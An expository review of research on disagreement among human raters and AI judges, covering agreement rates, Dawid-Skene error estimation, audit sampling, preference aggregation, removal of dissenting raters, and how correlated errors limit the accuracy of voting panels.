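Disagreement is more informative, at least when a question has one right answer. If two raters give opposite verdicts, one must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Raters who disagree on 30% of yes/no items are wrong at least 15% of the time on average. They could be wrong far more often, because this minimum leaves out the mistakes they share. The minimum also does not apply when both verdicts are defensible, as they may be when raters weigh style against detail.

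### How often experts agree

Lv and colleagues collected verdicts from three experts on each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.428. It was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348).

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared finished work from 44 occupations, such as legal, nursing and engineering documents. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

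| Study | Material | Time | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Two research reports, no ties allowed | 10 to 15 minutes suggested | 71.4% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work products | Over an hour on average | 71% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Three research reports, ties allowed | 45 to 50 minutes on average | 55.0% |

These figures are no higher than the 72.6% that Ouyang and colleagues found among contractors rating much shorter answers. The experts had harder material, so the comparison does not mean that expertise is useless.

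Measured agreement also depends on how researchers choose and score pairs. Lv's team kept only the two best reports for each question, since an obvious winner would have taught their model little. Hwang and colleagues allowed ties and counted it as a disagreement when only one of two experts called a tie. Agreement rose substantially when they compared only three systems of clearly different quality. They also report that giving half credit for one-sided ties raises agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. That cannot be right as described, because even half credit for every disagreement would raise it to only 77.5%.

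In *HealthBench* (2025), a test of AI answers to health questions, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well GPT-4.1 and individual physicians each matched other physicians' verdicts. GPT-4.1 matched those verdicts better than the average physician did in five of seven subject areas. It could therefore predict physicians' verdicts, but a grader that repeated physicians' common mistakes would also score well on this measure.

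A model can match expert labels more often than the experts agree with each other, though researchers sometimes treat that agreement as a ceiling. Lv and colleagues call the 71.4% agreement between their experts a practical upper bound for a model trained on their labels. Their model reached 65.7%. But each label was the majority choice of three experts, which is more reliable than one expert's choice. If the experts were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 71.4% agreement would mean that each was right about 83% of the time and the majority about 92% of the time. A perfect model would then match the labels about 92% of the time, so their model may have much more room to improve than they suggest.

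### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The Dawid-Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, gets more out of overlapping verdicts than a single agreement rate. It estimates each rater's error rates and the hidden right answers together. For outputs that are either right or wrong, it works like this:

1. Start with a guess about each output, such as the share of raters who approved it. Treat this as the probability that the output is right.
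2. Use these probabilities to estimate each rater's correct approval rate and false approval rate, along with the overall share of right outputs.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is right. A verdict from a rater with low error rates now counts for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the model estimates that 70% of outputs are right. Rater A approves 95% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, while raters B and C each approve 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones. A rejects an output that B and C approve. The probability that an output is right and gets these verdicts is 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0224. The probability that it is wrong and gets them is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0432. The output therefore has a 0.0224 / 0.0656, or 34%, chance of being right, even though two of the three raters approved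 it.

The method needs at least three raters. With two, there are five unknowns (two rates for each rater and the share of right outputs), but the pattern of verdicts gives only three independent numbers. With three, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers. The method also requires assuming that raters generally do better than chance. Otherwise the verdicts would fit equally well if the right and wrong outputs were swapped and each rater were wrong as often as they had seemed to be right.

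The most important assumption is that raters make mistakes independently, given the true answer. Suppose B and C both trust the same faulty AI assistant. They will agree more often than independent raters would, which will inflate the model's estimates of their accuracy. Its estimate of A's accuracy may then fall because A contradicts them, even when A is right. Difficult items cause a milder version of the problem, because everyone is more likely to get them wrong. Adding reference questions and fixing their answers in the calculation helps, provided the raters' shared mistakes also show up on those questions.

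### Correcting an approval rate

Once a developer knows a reviewer's two rates, the developer can estimate how many outputs are really right. The reviewer approves some right outputs and some wrong ones, so

approval rate = correct approval rate × true accuracy + false approval rate × (1 − true accuracy)

Rearranging gives

true accuracy = (approval rate − false approval rate) / (correct approval rate − false approval rate)

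Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones. If the reviewer approves 78% of a model's outputs overall, the model's true accuracy is (0.78 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 80%. The approval rate is close to the true accuracy only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If the same reviewer approved 48% of another model's outputs, that model's true accuracy would be 30%.

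The correction works only if the rates still hold for the outputs under review. If the AI's errors have become subtler and the false approval rate is now 0.5, an approval rate of 78% means a true accuracy of 70%. A 93% approval rate with the original rates would imply 105% accuracy, which is impossible, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calculates how uncertain the corrected figure is. Dividing by the gap between the two rates magnifies every error in the inputs. In the example the gap is 0.6, so a one-point error in the approval rate becomes a 1.7-point error in the estimate. With a gap of 0.1, it would become a ten-point error.

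Uncertainty about the reviewer's error rates can easily outweigh the uncertainty from judging a limited number of outputs. Suppose the developer measured those error rates on 100 right and 100 wrong outputs, and the reviewer then judged 1,000 new ones. By Choi and colleagues' formula, an estimate that 80% of the new outputs are right would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Judging a million outputs instead would reduce the margin only to about 8 points. Testing the reviewer on more outputs already known to be right or wrong would reduce it far more.

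### Choosing which outputs to audit

A company with thousands of outputs can usually check only a few hundred. Checking those in which the model seems least confident helps find errors but gives a poor estimate of overall accuracy. Suppose the model has high confidence in 90% of outputs, of which 85% are right, and low confidence in the other 10%, of which 40% are right. Overall accuracy is 80.5%, but auditing only the low-confidence outputs would give an estimate of 40%.

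In Choi and colleagues' audit design, the model gives each answer a confidence score. The auditor sorts the answers into bands by score, draws a random sample from each band, and has people check the samples. To estimate overall accuracy, the auditor multiplies each band's accuracy by its share of all outputs and adds up the results. The estimate is sound even if the model is badly overconfident, because the score only determines which band an answer goes into.

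The team tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the exam collection MMLU-Pro. The model answered 80.54% correctly. They simulated thousands of audits, using the published answers in place of human checkers. When they divided 200 checks among the bands in proportion to their size, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points. Dividing the checks equally raised it to 4.56 points, because too many went to bands with few answers.

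A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Sorting by confidence therefore saved roughly a fifth of the checks when done well, but it was less accurate than not sorting when every confidence band got the same number of checks.

### Why few AI judges saved human labels

A developer could instead have an AI judge every output and use people only to measure the judge's two rates. The approval-rate formula then corrects the judge's verdicts. Choi and colleagues compared how many human labels this method needs with how many a plain random audit needs for the same precision. They had eight models judge each other's answers, giving 56 judge-model pairs. The AI judge saved human labels in only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, a similar collection with images.

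Many judges approved too many wrong answers. When a model is right 80% of the time, a judge that approves every answer is also right 80% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit.

If p is the model's true accuracy, s the judge's correct approval rate and f its false approval rate, the number of labels a direct audit needs, divided by the number needed with the judge, is

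p(1 − p)(s − f)² / [p√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − p)√(f(1 − f))]²

An AI judge saves human labels when the number needed without it, divided by the number needed with it, is above 1. If 80% of outputs are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 30% of the incorrect ones, it is right 86% of the time. But the ratio is only 0.52, so the developer would need nearly twice as many human labels as without the judge. If the judge instead accepts 98% of the correct outputs and 10% of the incorrect ones, the ratio is about 4.2. The best pairing in the study was GPT-5.5 judging a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a ratio of 1.45.

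Even the results for the six successful pairings are somewhat optimistic, because the formula assumes that the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, and that outputs already sorted into right and wrong are available for testing it. Once the researchers counted the cost of running the judges, the best pairing saved money only if a human label cost more than about 9 cents, and the worst of the six only if a label cost more than $21.55. These were exam questions, where a judge has to be able to answer the question itself to spot a mistake. The results might be better for tasks such as checking a summary against its source.

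### What published studies leave out

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, which Tallam cites, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 284 papers from major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer AI-written text. More than half of the papers did not report whether their human reviewers agreed with one another.

Only 46% of the papers reported agreement between raters. Some papers had only one rater and so had no agreement to report, but the share was just 51% even among papers with several raters. About 30% explained how they resolved disagreements, and 22% described any procedure for ensuring the quality of ratings. These figures are generous because the researchers counted any mention, however brief. In a check on only five papers, the researchers' own readers agreed with each other on 81% of yes/no questions about the papers, with a kappa of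 0.51.

*LongEval* (2023) surveyed 44 papers in which people evaluated summaries of long documents, and found that 12 (27%) reported agreement between raters. Reporting may have improved a little, but the increase could also be because the two surveys covered different kinds of papers.

Sample size gets even less attention. Only 9% of the 284 papers reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and none used a power analysis, a calculation of how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The median paper that gave its sample size had people judge 170 items. If raters prefer one system in 55% of 170 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 62%, so the other system could still be better. A study would need about 780 comparisons to reliably detect a preference of that size.

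## Deciding whether disagreement is error or a difference of view

Two raters may choose different answers because one of them misread something, or because they want different things. If a developer treats a real difference of view as error, the trained model will not reflect what some of its users want. Mistakes will stay in the training data if the developer accepts them as differences of view.

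Error and differences of view are both common causes of disagreement between raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several raters compared the same pairs of AI answers. Raters favoured opposite answers, at least one of them strongly, in 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The researchers read samples of these conflicts and recorded their causes, often more than one per conflict. Differing preferences about length contributed to 38% of the sampled conflicts in the first dataset and 44% in the second, and prompts with more than one reasonable reading contributed to 20% and 22%. Errors in an answer, which some raters missed or thought unimportant, contributed to 14% and 24%. These shares are rough because the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa of about 0.6).

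### Testing for the source

| Source of disagreement | Test | Sign of this source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Show the rater the item again | The rater changes the answer and calls the first one a mistake | Collect more ratings |
| Unclear instructions | Ask for reasons, then rewrite the guideline | Raters describe different rules, and agree more on new items after the rewrite | Rate the old items again |
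| Ambiguous prompt | Ask raters what the user wanted | Each rater's choice fits their own reading | Clarify the prompt, or accept an answer for each reading |
| Unequal expertise | Compare experts with other raters, then show everyone the missing fact | The other raters switch to the experts' answer | Send such items to experts |
| Different values | Compare groups of raters | The gap remains when everyone has the same facts and instructions | Keep the views separate and decide whose should count |
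| No settled opinion | Repeat, reword or reorder the item | The rating changes and the rater can give no reason | Drop the rating or give it less weight |

Developers can learn more from repeated items if they also check the direction of the changes. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, had two people label passages that included 80 hidden repeats. One person gave the same label again to 61 of the repeats, and the other to 67. One of them switched to the label "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks more like occasional slips than growing irritation.

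Asking raters for their reasons helps show whether they disagree because the prompt is unclear or because their tastes differ. In one prompt from Zhang and colleagues' data, the user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described what such a server does, while the other imitated its command line. Raters who disagreed about these answers may have had the same standards but different ideas of what the user wanted.

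Rewriting a guideline can fix a misunderstanding, but it can also hide a difference of view. For example, when someone asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. A rule that raters should always prefer the shorter answer would produce near-perfect agreement, but users would still differ about how much detail they want. If agreement rises after a rewrite, that is good evidence that raters were confused before only if they say the new wording matches what they had been trying to judge.

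Disagreement between groups can also have several causes. Nurses and office workers who disagree about a dosage probably know different things, and showing both groups the prescribing information should settle it. More information probably won't settle a disagreement about whether a blunt answer to a dying patient is cruel. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, notes that the causes interact, since people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in consistently different ways. A developer should clear up the wording and the facts before concluding that two groups have different values.

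### Answers without a settled opinion

People often answer questions they have no opinion about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this also happens in ratings for RLHF. They cite survey research from 1964 in which people asked the same political questions at different times gave nearly random answers on some issues.

The researchers distinguish four kinds of rating. A "non-attitude" is an answer from someone with no preference, and they recommend dropping it or giving it less weight. A "constructed preference" is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so developers should ask better questions and interpret the answers cautiously. A "measurement artifact" comes from a faulty task or a rater who misunderstood it, and developers should fix the task or screen the raters. The researchers consider only the fourth kind, genuine preferences, fully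 suitable for training.

They propose four checks on whether a rater is consistent:

- rating the same item at different times
- rating the same content in different words
- rating the same options in a different order
- rating different items that involve the same value

The researchers used the first two checks on two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers compared pairs of similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the overall 20%, unless a few consistent raters supplied most of the pairs or the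 median leaves out raters with no inconsistencies.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person gave different scores to an identical prompt and answer. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These classifications depend on the researchers' judgement, largely about whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about. Because the 44 cases include only scores that changed, the 57% classified as non-attitudes is not an estimate for all ratings.

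PluriHarms compared raters' scores on three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. This may show sensitivity to wording, but a single difference that large could also be a mistake.

Inconsistent raters also tended to be more lenient. Those who were more consistent than the median scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. (The paper's summary describes the 13 points as the effect of this removal, but it is the gap between the two halves of the raters.)

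The reversals show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. With only a few raters per prompt, removing raters at random would also reverse some majorities. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour strict raters over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

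These checks, like any repeated rating, cannot detect a consistent bias. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The difference would show up only if someone asked them or compared their patterns of answers.

### Tiredness and working conditions

A rater's judgement can also change during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records from 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 small images. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate, passing only six of ten attention checks. Two others passed the checks although their accuracy changed gradually. The researchers chose these three because their accuracy changed, so they do not show how common such changes are.

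In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. In later batches, two students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which may mean they were paying less attention. Working faster did not explain the decline, because the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable.

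Timing was the strongest predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that exams and deadlines spread out the work in later batches. Students working at the same time could also have talked to each other, which would have inflated the early agreement. The study was observational and had only three raters, so it cannot separate these explanations from fatigue.

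Tiredness distorts ratings most when it pushes many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a fifth of ratings came from strained raters, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such answers, the overall share of choices going to those answers would rise by three points. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

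This is a hypothesis, and the numbers are illustrative. Most evidence of strain comes from people who moderate content or label it for safety, and little direct evidence covers people who compare AI answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters exposed to more distressing material will more strongly prefer validating answers. Testing that would require rater records that companies do not usually publish.

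### What averaging does to real differences

Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer answer A, which is worth 1 unit more to them than B, and the other 40% strongly prefer B, which is worth 5 units more to them than A. A wins 60% of comparisons, but B is better on average by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units per user.

A vote records which answer a rater prefers, but not how strongly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which makes the answers slightly more convenient for most users but may leave poorer students unaware that they can afford college.

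The researchers use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a student's family income. They prove that standard preference learning combines differences in hidden context the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters rank it above the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can assign any scores, and comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs.

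The Borda count follows the majority when there are two answers, but it may not when there are more. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers in 60% of comparisons, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A in only 40% of comparisons but beats C every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model will score B highest, even though most raters prefer A. If the developer had left out C, A would have come first.

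Raters can exploit this rule by misreporting their preferences. If those who favour A falsely say they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins with 60%. To do this, the raters would need to know how training works and which answers were competing with A.

Preference learning ranks answers by average benefit in some cases, for example when the differences between raters act like random noise of the same kind for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that order from comparisons alone. Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer would supply the missing information, although some would exaggerate, and one person's 5 may not mean the same as another's. The researchers also warn that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

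### Learning a range of scores

An ordinary reward model gives two answers equal scores whether every rater is indifferent between them or half the raters love one and half love the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead. One version predicts an average score and a spread. A wide spread means the answer's value depends on something missing from the model's input, such as who is judging.

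They tested this on a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which instruction each rater had followed. With the average-and-spread version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two. A drop like this is a sign of missing information, but a person still has to work out what that information is.

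The spread can also make training more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Another version of the new method did so 32% of the time when researchers ranked answers by their average scores, but 13% when they used a score near the bottom of each range. This version's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. Ranking by the bottom of the range suits safety, where one serious objection may matter more than general approval. For questions of taste, it could favour bland answers because nobody objects to them.

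### Acceptable answers that lose the vote

Choosing one winner can discard good answers that raters don't object to. Malaysia's independence, for example, can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (*Hidden Consensus*, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to 107 questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each question, three people judged three answers separately and could accept as many as they liked.

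For 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three raters. A system that kept only the top answer would discard the others. If the raters had been required to choose one answer, the data would have shown a winner even when they thought the others were no worse.

However, the 79% is weak evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For instance, when a question described a proverb that someone might take as an insult, people accepted both practical advice and an explanation of the proverb as a gentle invitation. Chua and colleagues propose that training should preserve every answer that is valid from some reasonable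 viewpoint, but they did not train a model or offer a method for doing this.

### Modelling groups and individual raters

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to keep every label instead of only the majority's choice. That may not be enough if the reward model still produces a single score. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted a clear winner for disputed pairs much as they did for pairs on which raters agreed, even when trained on every label. Models that learned a distribution of scores distinguished the two kinds of pair better. Their probability of ranking a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random agreed pair was 0.16 higher.

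Another option is to estimate a separate right answer for each group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does this with a relative of the Dawid-Skene model. The method assumes that each rater either gives their own group's answer or answers carelessly, and it estimates how often each rater is careless. The researchers tested it on simulated ratings from 150 people, 80% in one group and 20% in the other. As the groups disagreed on more items, standard methods increasingly gave the majority's answer for both groups, while NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's answers. Its estimates of each rater's carefulness had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes one right answer for everyone. The test favoured NUTMEG because the simulated groups behaved as the method assumes. People within a real group also disagree, and the developer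 has to know or guess who belongs to which group.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, model each rater individually and let the developer choose whose views count. They applied this to judging whether online comments are toxic:

1. A model learns to predict how each rater in the dataset would score a new comment, using the text, the rater's identity and the rater's groups.
2. The developer specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men.
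3. The system repeatedly draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their scores and averages them for each jury.
4. The median of these averages becomes the verdict.

The predictions for individual raters were off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives each comment one score. A version that used only raters' groups was off by 0.81, so group membership captured only part of how people differed. The improvement was especially large for Black raters, for whom the average prediction error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

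Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. The share of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the juries' verdicts differed from the standard model's on 14% of comments. The choice of jury therefore has practical effects, but this result cannot establish which jury is right. A developer may have good reason to give more seats to people whom the abuse targets, but the right answer to a factual question does not depend on who sits on the jury.

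### The risk of removing dissenters

Developers often remove raters who disagree with the others, assuming they are careless. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly. The first had 123 people rating the safety of conversations, 19 of them spammers, and the second had 207 crowd workers answering a survey about their work, 40 of them spammers.

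One study compared three common filters for spammers, including one that removes the raters with the lowest average kappa, a measure of agreement between raters. Most spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer almost every time, whereas the filters worked best against random answers. Someone who always clicks the most common answer will often agree with the others, so a filter based on agreement can keep them and remove a careful rater with an unusual view.

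Removing more than about 5% of raters generally moved the average ratings further from the genuine raters' averages, even though spammers made up 15% and 19% of the two groups. So a developer who knew the number of spammers and removed that many raters could still make the data worse.

Filtering out raters who disagree with the majority can cause problems on questions of fact as well as opinion. If four raters approve a medical answer and a pharmacist rejects it because of a dangerous drug interaction, the filter will count against the pharmacist. Before removing a dissenter, a developer can test them on questions with known answers, repeat some items and read their reasons. Someone who gives the same answer to every item will probably fail these checks, while the pharmacist should pass.

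## Combining several raters or a panel into one verdict

When raters disagree about a question that has a right answer, such as whether a contract summary gives the correct notice period, a developer can combine their judgements into one verdict. The combined verdict is usually more accurate than the average rater's, and the size of the improvement depends largely on whether the raters make the same mistakes.

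### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge. His jury theorem assumes that a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and that each voter independently picks the right one with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises with each pair of voters added to an odd-sized panel and approaches 100%. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

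If three raters are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right on 34.3% of items and exactly two on 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A majority of five such raters is right 83.7% of the time. If each rater were right only 40% of the time, a majority of three would be right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%.

Independence is the hard condition to meet. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that members of many expert panels see the same evidence, so a flaw in it can mislead them all.

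Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the jury theorem's two main assumptions, independence and competence, are hard to satisfy together. Raters' mistakes look more independent when we consider one item at a time, because anything misleading about that item is then the same for everyone. But on a misleading item, raters may be right less than half the time, which would violate the competence assumption.

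### What shared error does to a vote

Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time on four fifths of items and 30% of the time on the rest, where a confident tone misleads most raters. Each rater is then right 70% of the time overall.

| Raters | Right 70% of the time on every item | Right 80% on most items, 30% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% |
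| 13 | 93.8% | 80.7% |
| Very many | close to 100% | close to 80% |

As the panel grows, it gets the ordinary items right more often and the misleading ones wrong more often. Accuracy here is highest with thirteen raters. Beyond that, the panel loses more on the misleading items than it gains on the others, and its accuracy gradually falls back to 80%, so a panel of thousands does no better than a single rater who is right 80% of the time on every item.

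The effective number of raters expresses this loss in one figure. If n raters make errors with an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent raters. The correlation is 0 when one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely, and 1 when they always err together. Five raters with r = 0.4 count as about 1.9, and no panel with that correlation can count as more than 1 / 0.4, or 2.5.

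In the example with misleading items, r is about 0.19, so five raters are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones. Their accuracy of 78.6% is close to that of three independent raters. However, the formula describes averages, and it can overstate the accuracy of a majority vote. It implies that a huge panel in this example is equivalent to about five independent raters, who would reach 83.7%, but the panel actually reaches only 80%.

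### How independent are AI judges?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine AI models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the majority choice of 100 people. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent votes.

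The panel of nine AI judges was right 72.0% of the time. In a simulation where the same judges made errors independently, the panel was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A developer who treats a unanimous AI panel as near-certain would therefore greatly underestimate its error rate.

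Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average error correlation was only 0.047 higher between models from the same company than between models from different companies, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may have a different correlation.

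Kohli also estimated that ten people would count as four to six independent votes, about twice the estimate for the AI judges. This comparison favours people, because the reference answer was the majority choice of the same crowd.

### More raters, better raters or weighted votes

If raters err independently, adding raters can make up for limited skill, but it takes many of them. A majority vote of three raters who are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time. Matching that takes nine raters who are each right 70% of the time. When raters share errors, choosing better raters is safer than adding more, provided the better raters do better on the items the others get wrong.

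Adding weaker raters can lower accuracy. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time, four others are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A simple majority of the five is right 89.0% of the time, slightly less than the best rater alone. When errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that rater's accuracy. The strongest rater's vote then counts about 2.6 times as much as each of the others, so it decides the verdict unless all four disagree with it. Weighting the votes this way raises accuracy to 91.7%.

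To set these weights, the developer has to estimate each rater's accuracy, either from reference questions or with a method such as Dawid-Skene. Mistaken estimates can undo the benefit of weighting. This weighting also treats raters' errors as independent, so it counts the same mistake twice when two raters trust the same faulty source.

In Kohli's experiment, weighting the judges by their measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. The gain was small because the judges were similarly accurate, ranging from 64% to 72%. The Dawid-Skene method lowered the panel's accuracy to 70.7%. The best single judge scored 71.8% on this dataset and beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points on three others. Identifying the best judge requires known answers, but a developer who has them should test that judge alone before paying for all nine.

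These results come from AI judges on short classification tasks. Weights may still be useful for combining human raters, whose skills may differ much more.

### When two expert panels judge the same work

Giving the same items to two separate panels shows how much a verdict depends on who judges it. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, have done this twice with submitted papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, from 2014. Two committees judged 166 papers and disagreed about whether to accept 43 (26%). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

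*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 882 papers. Two committees reviewed each paper. Each committee usually had at least three reviewers and an area chair, a more senior researcher who recommended a decision. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), compared with the 35.1% expected if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

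The right decision on some of these papers was unclear. Counting near misses as agreement, such as a rejection that the area chair thought could go the other way, lowered the disagreement rate to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite verdicts, so a unanimous panel of experts is weaker evidence than it looks.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for generous and harsh markers, half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from opinions particular to one reviewer. They treat this as matching the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But the estimate is for single reviewers. Averaging three reviewers' scores should cancel out part of their individual opinions, so under the same model the correlation between the committees' averages should have been about 0.75. The lower observed correlation suggests that members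 of one committee shared something that the other committee lacked. They may have influenced one another, or area chairs may have picked reviewers with similar views.

As with individual raters, agreement between committees does not show that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation (0.05) between reviewers' scores and later citations among 414 accepted papers, although higher-scoring papers did earn more citations among those the conference rejected. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. *APRES* (2026), which describes an AI system for revising and evaluating papers, reports that committees of AI reviewers can be much more consistent than human ones. That could be because the AI reviewers make the same mistakes, as Kohli's unanimous errors illustrate.

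### When one reviewer finds the flaw

A vote works best when every member has examined the same thing, but reviewers of long outputs often notice different problems. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) breaks the 2021 NeurIPS reviews into separate criticisms and estimates that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that would eventually come up as more reviewers were added. Only 34.3% of one committee's criticisms were also raised by a second committee.

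Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a serious error in a bad report and a 5% chance of wrongly finding one in a sound report. If the panel rejects a report only when at least two reviewers find a serious error, it catches 21.6% of the bad reports, fewer than the 30% that one reviewer would catch alone. If a single objection is enough, it catches 65.7% of the bad reports but also rejects 14.3% of the sound ones.

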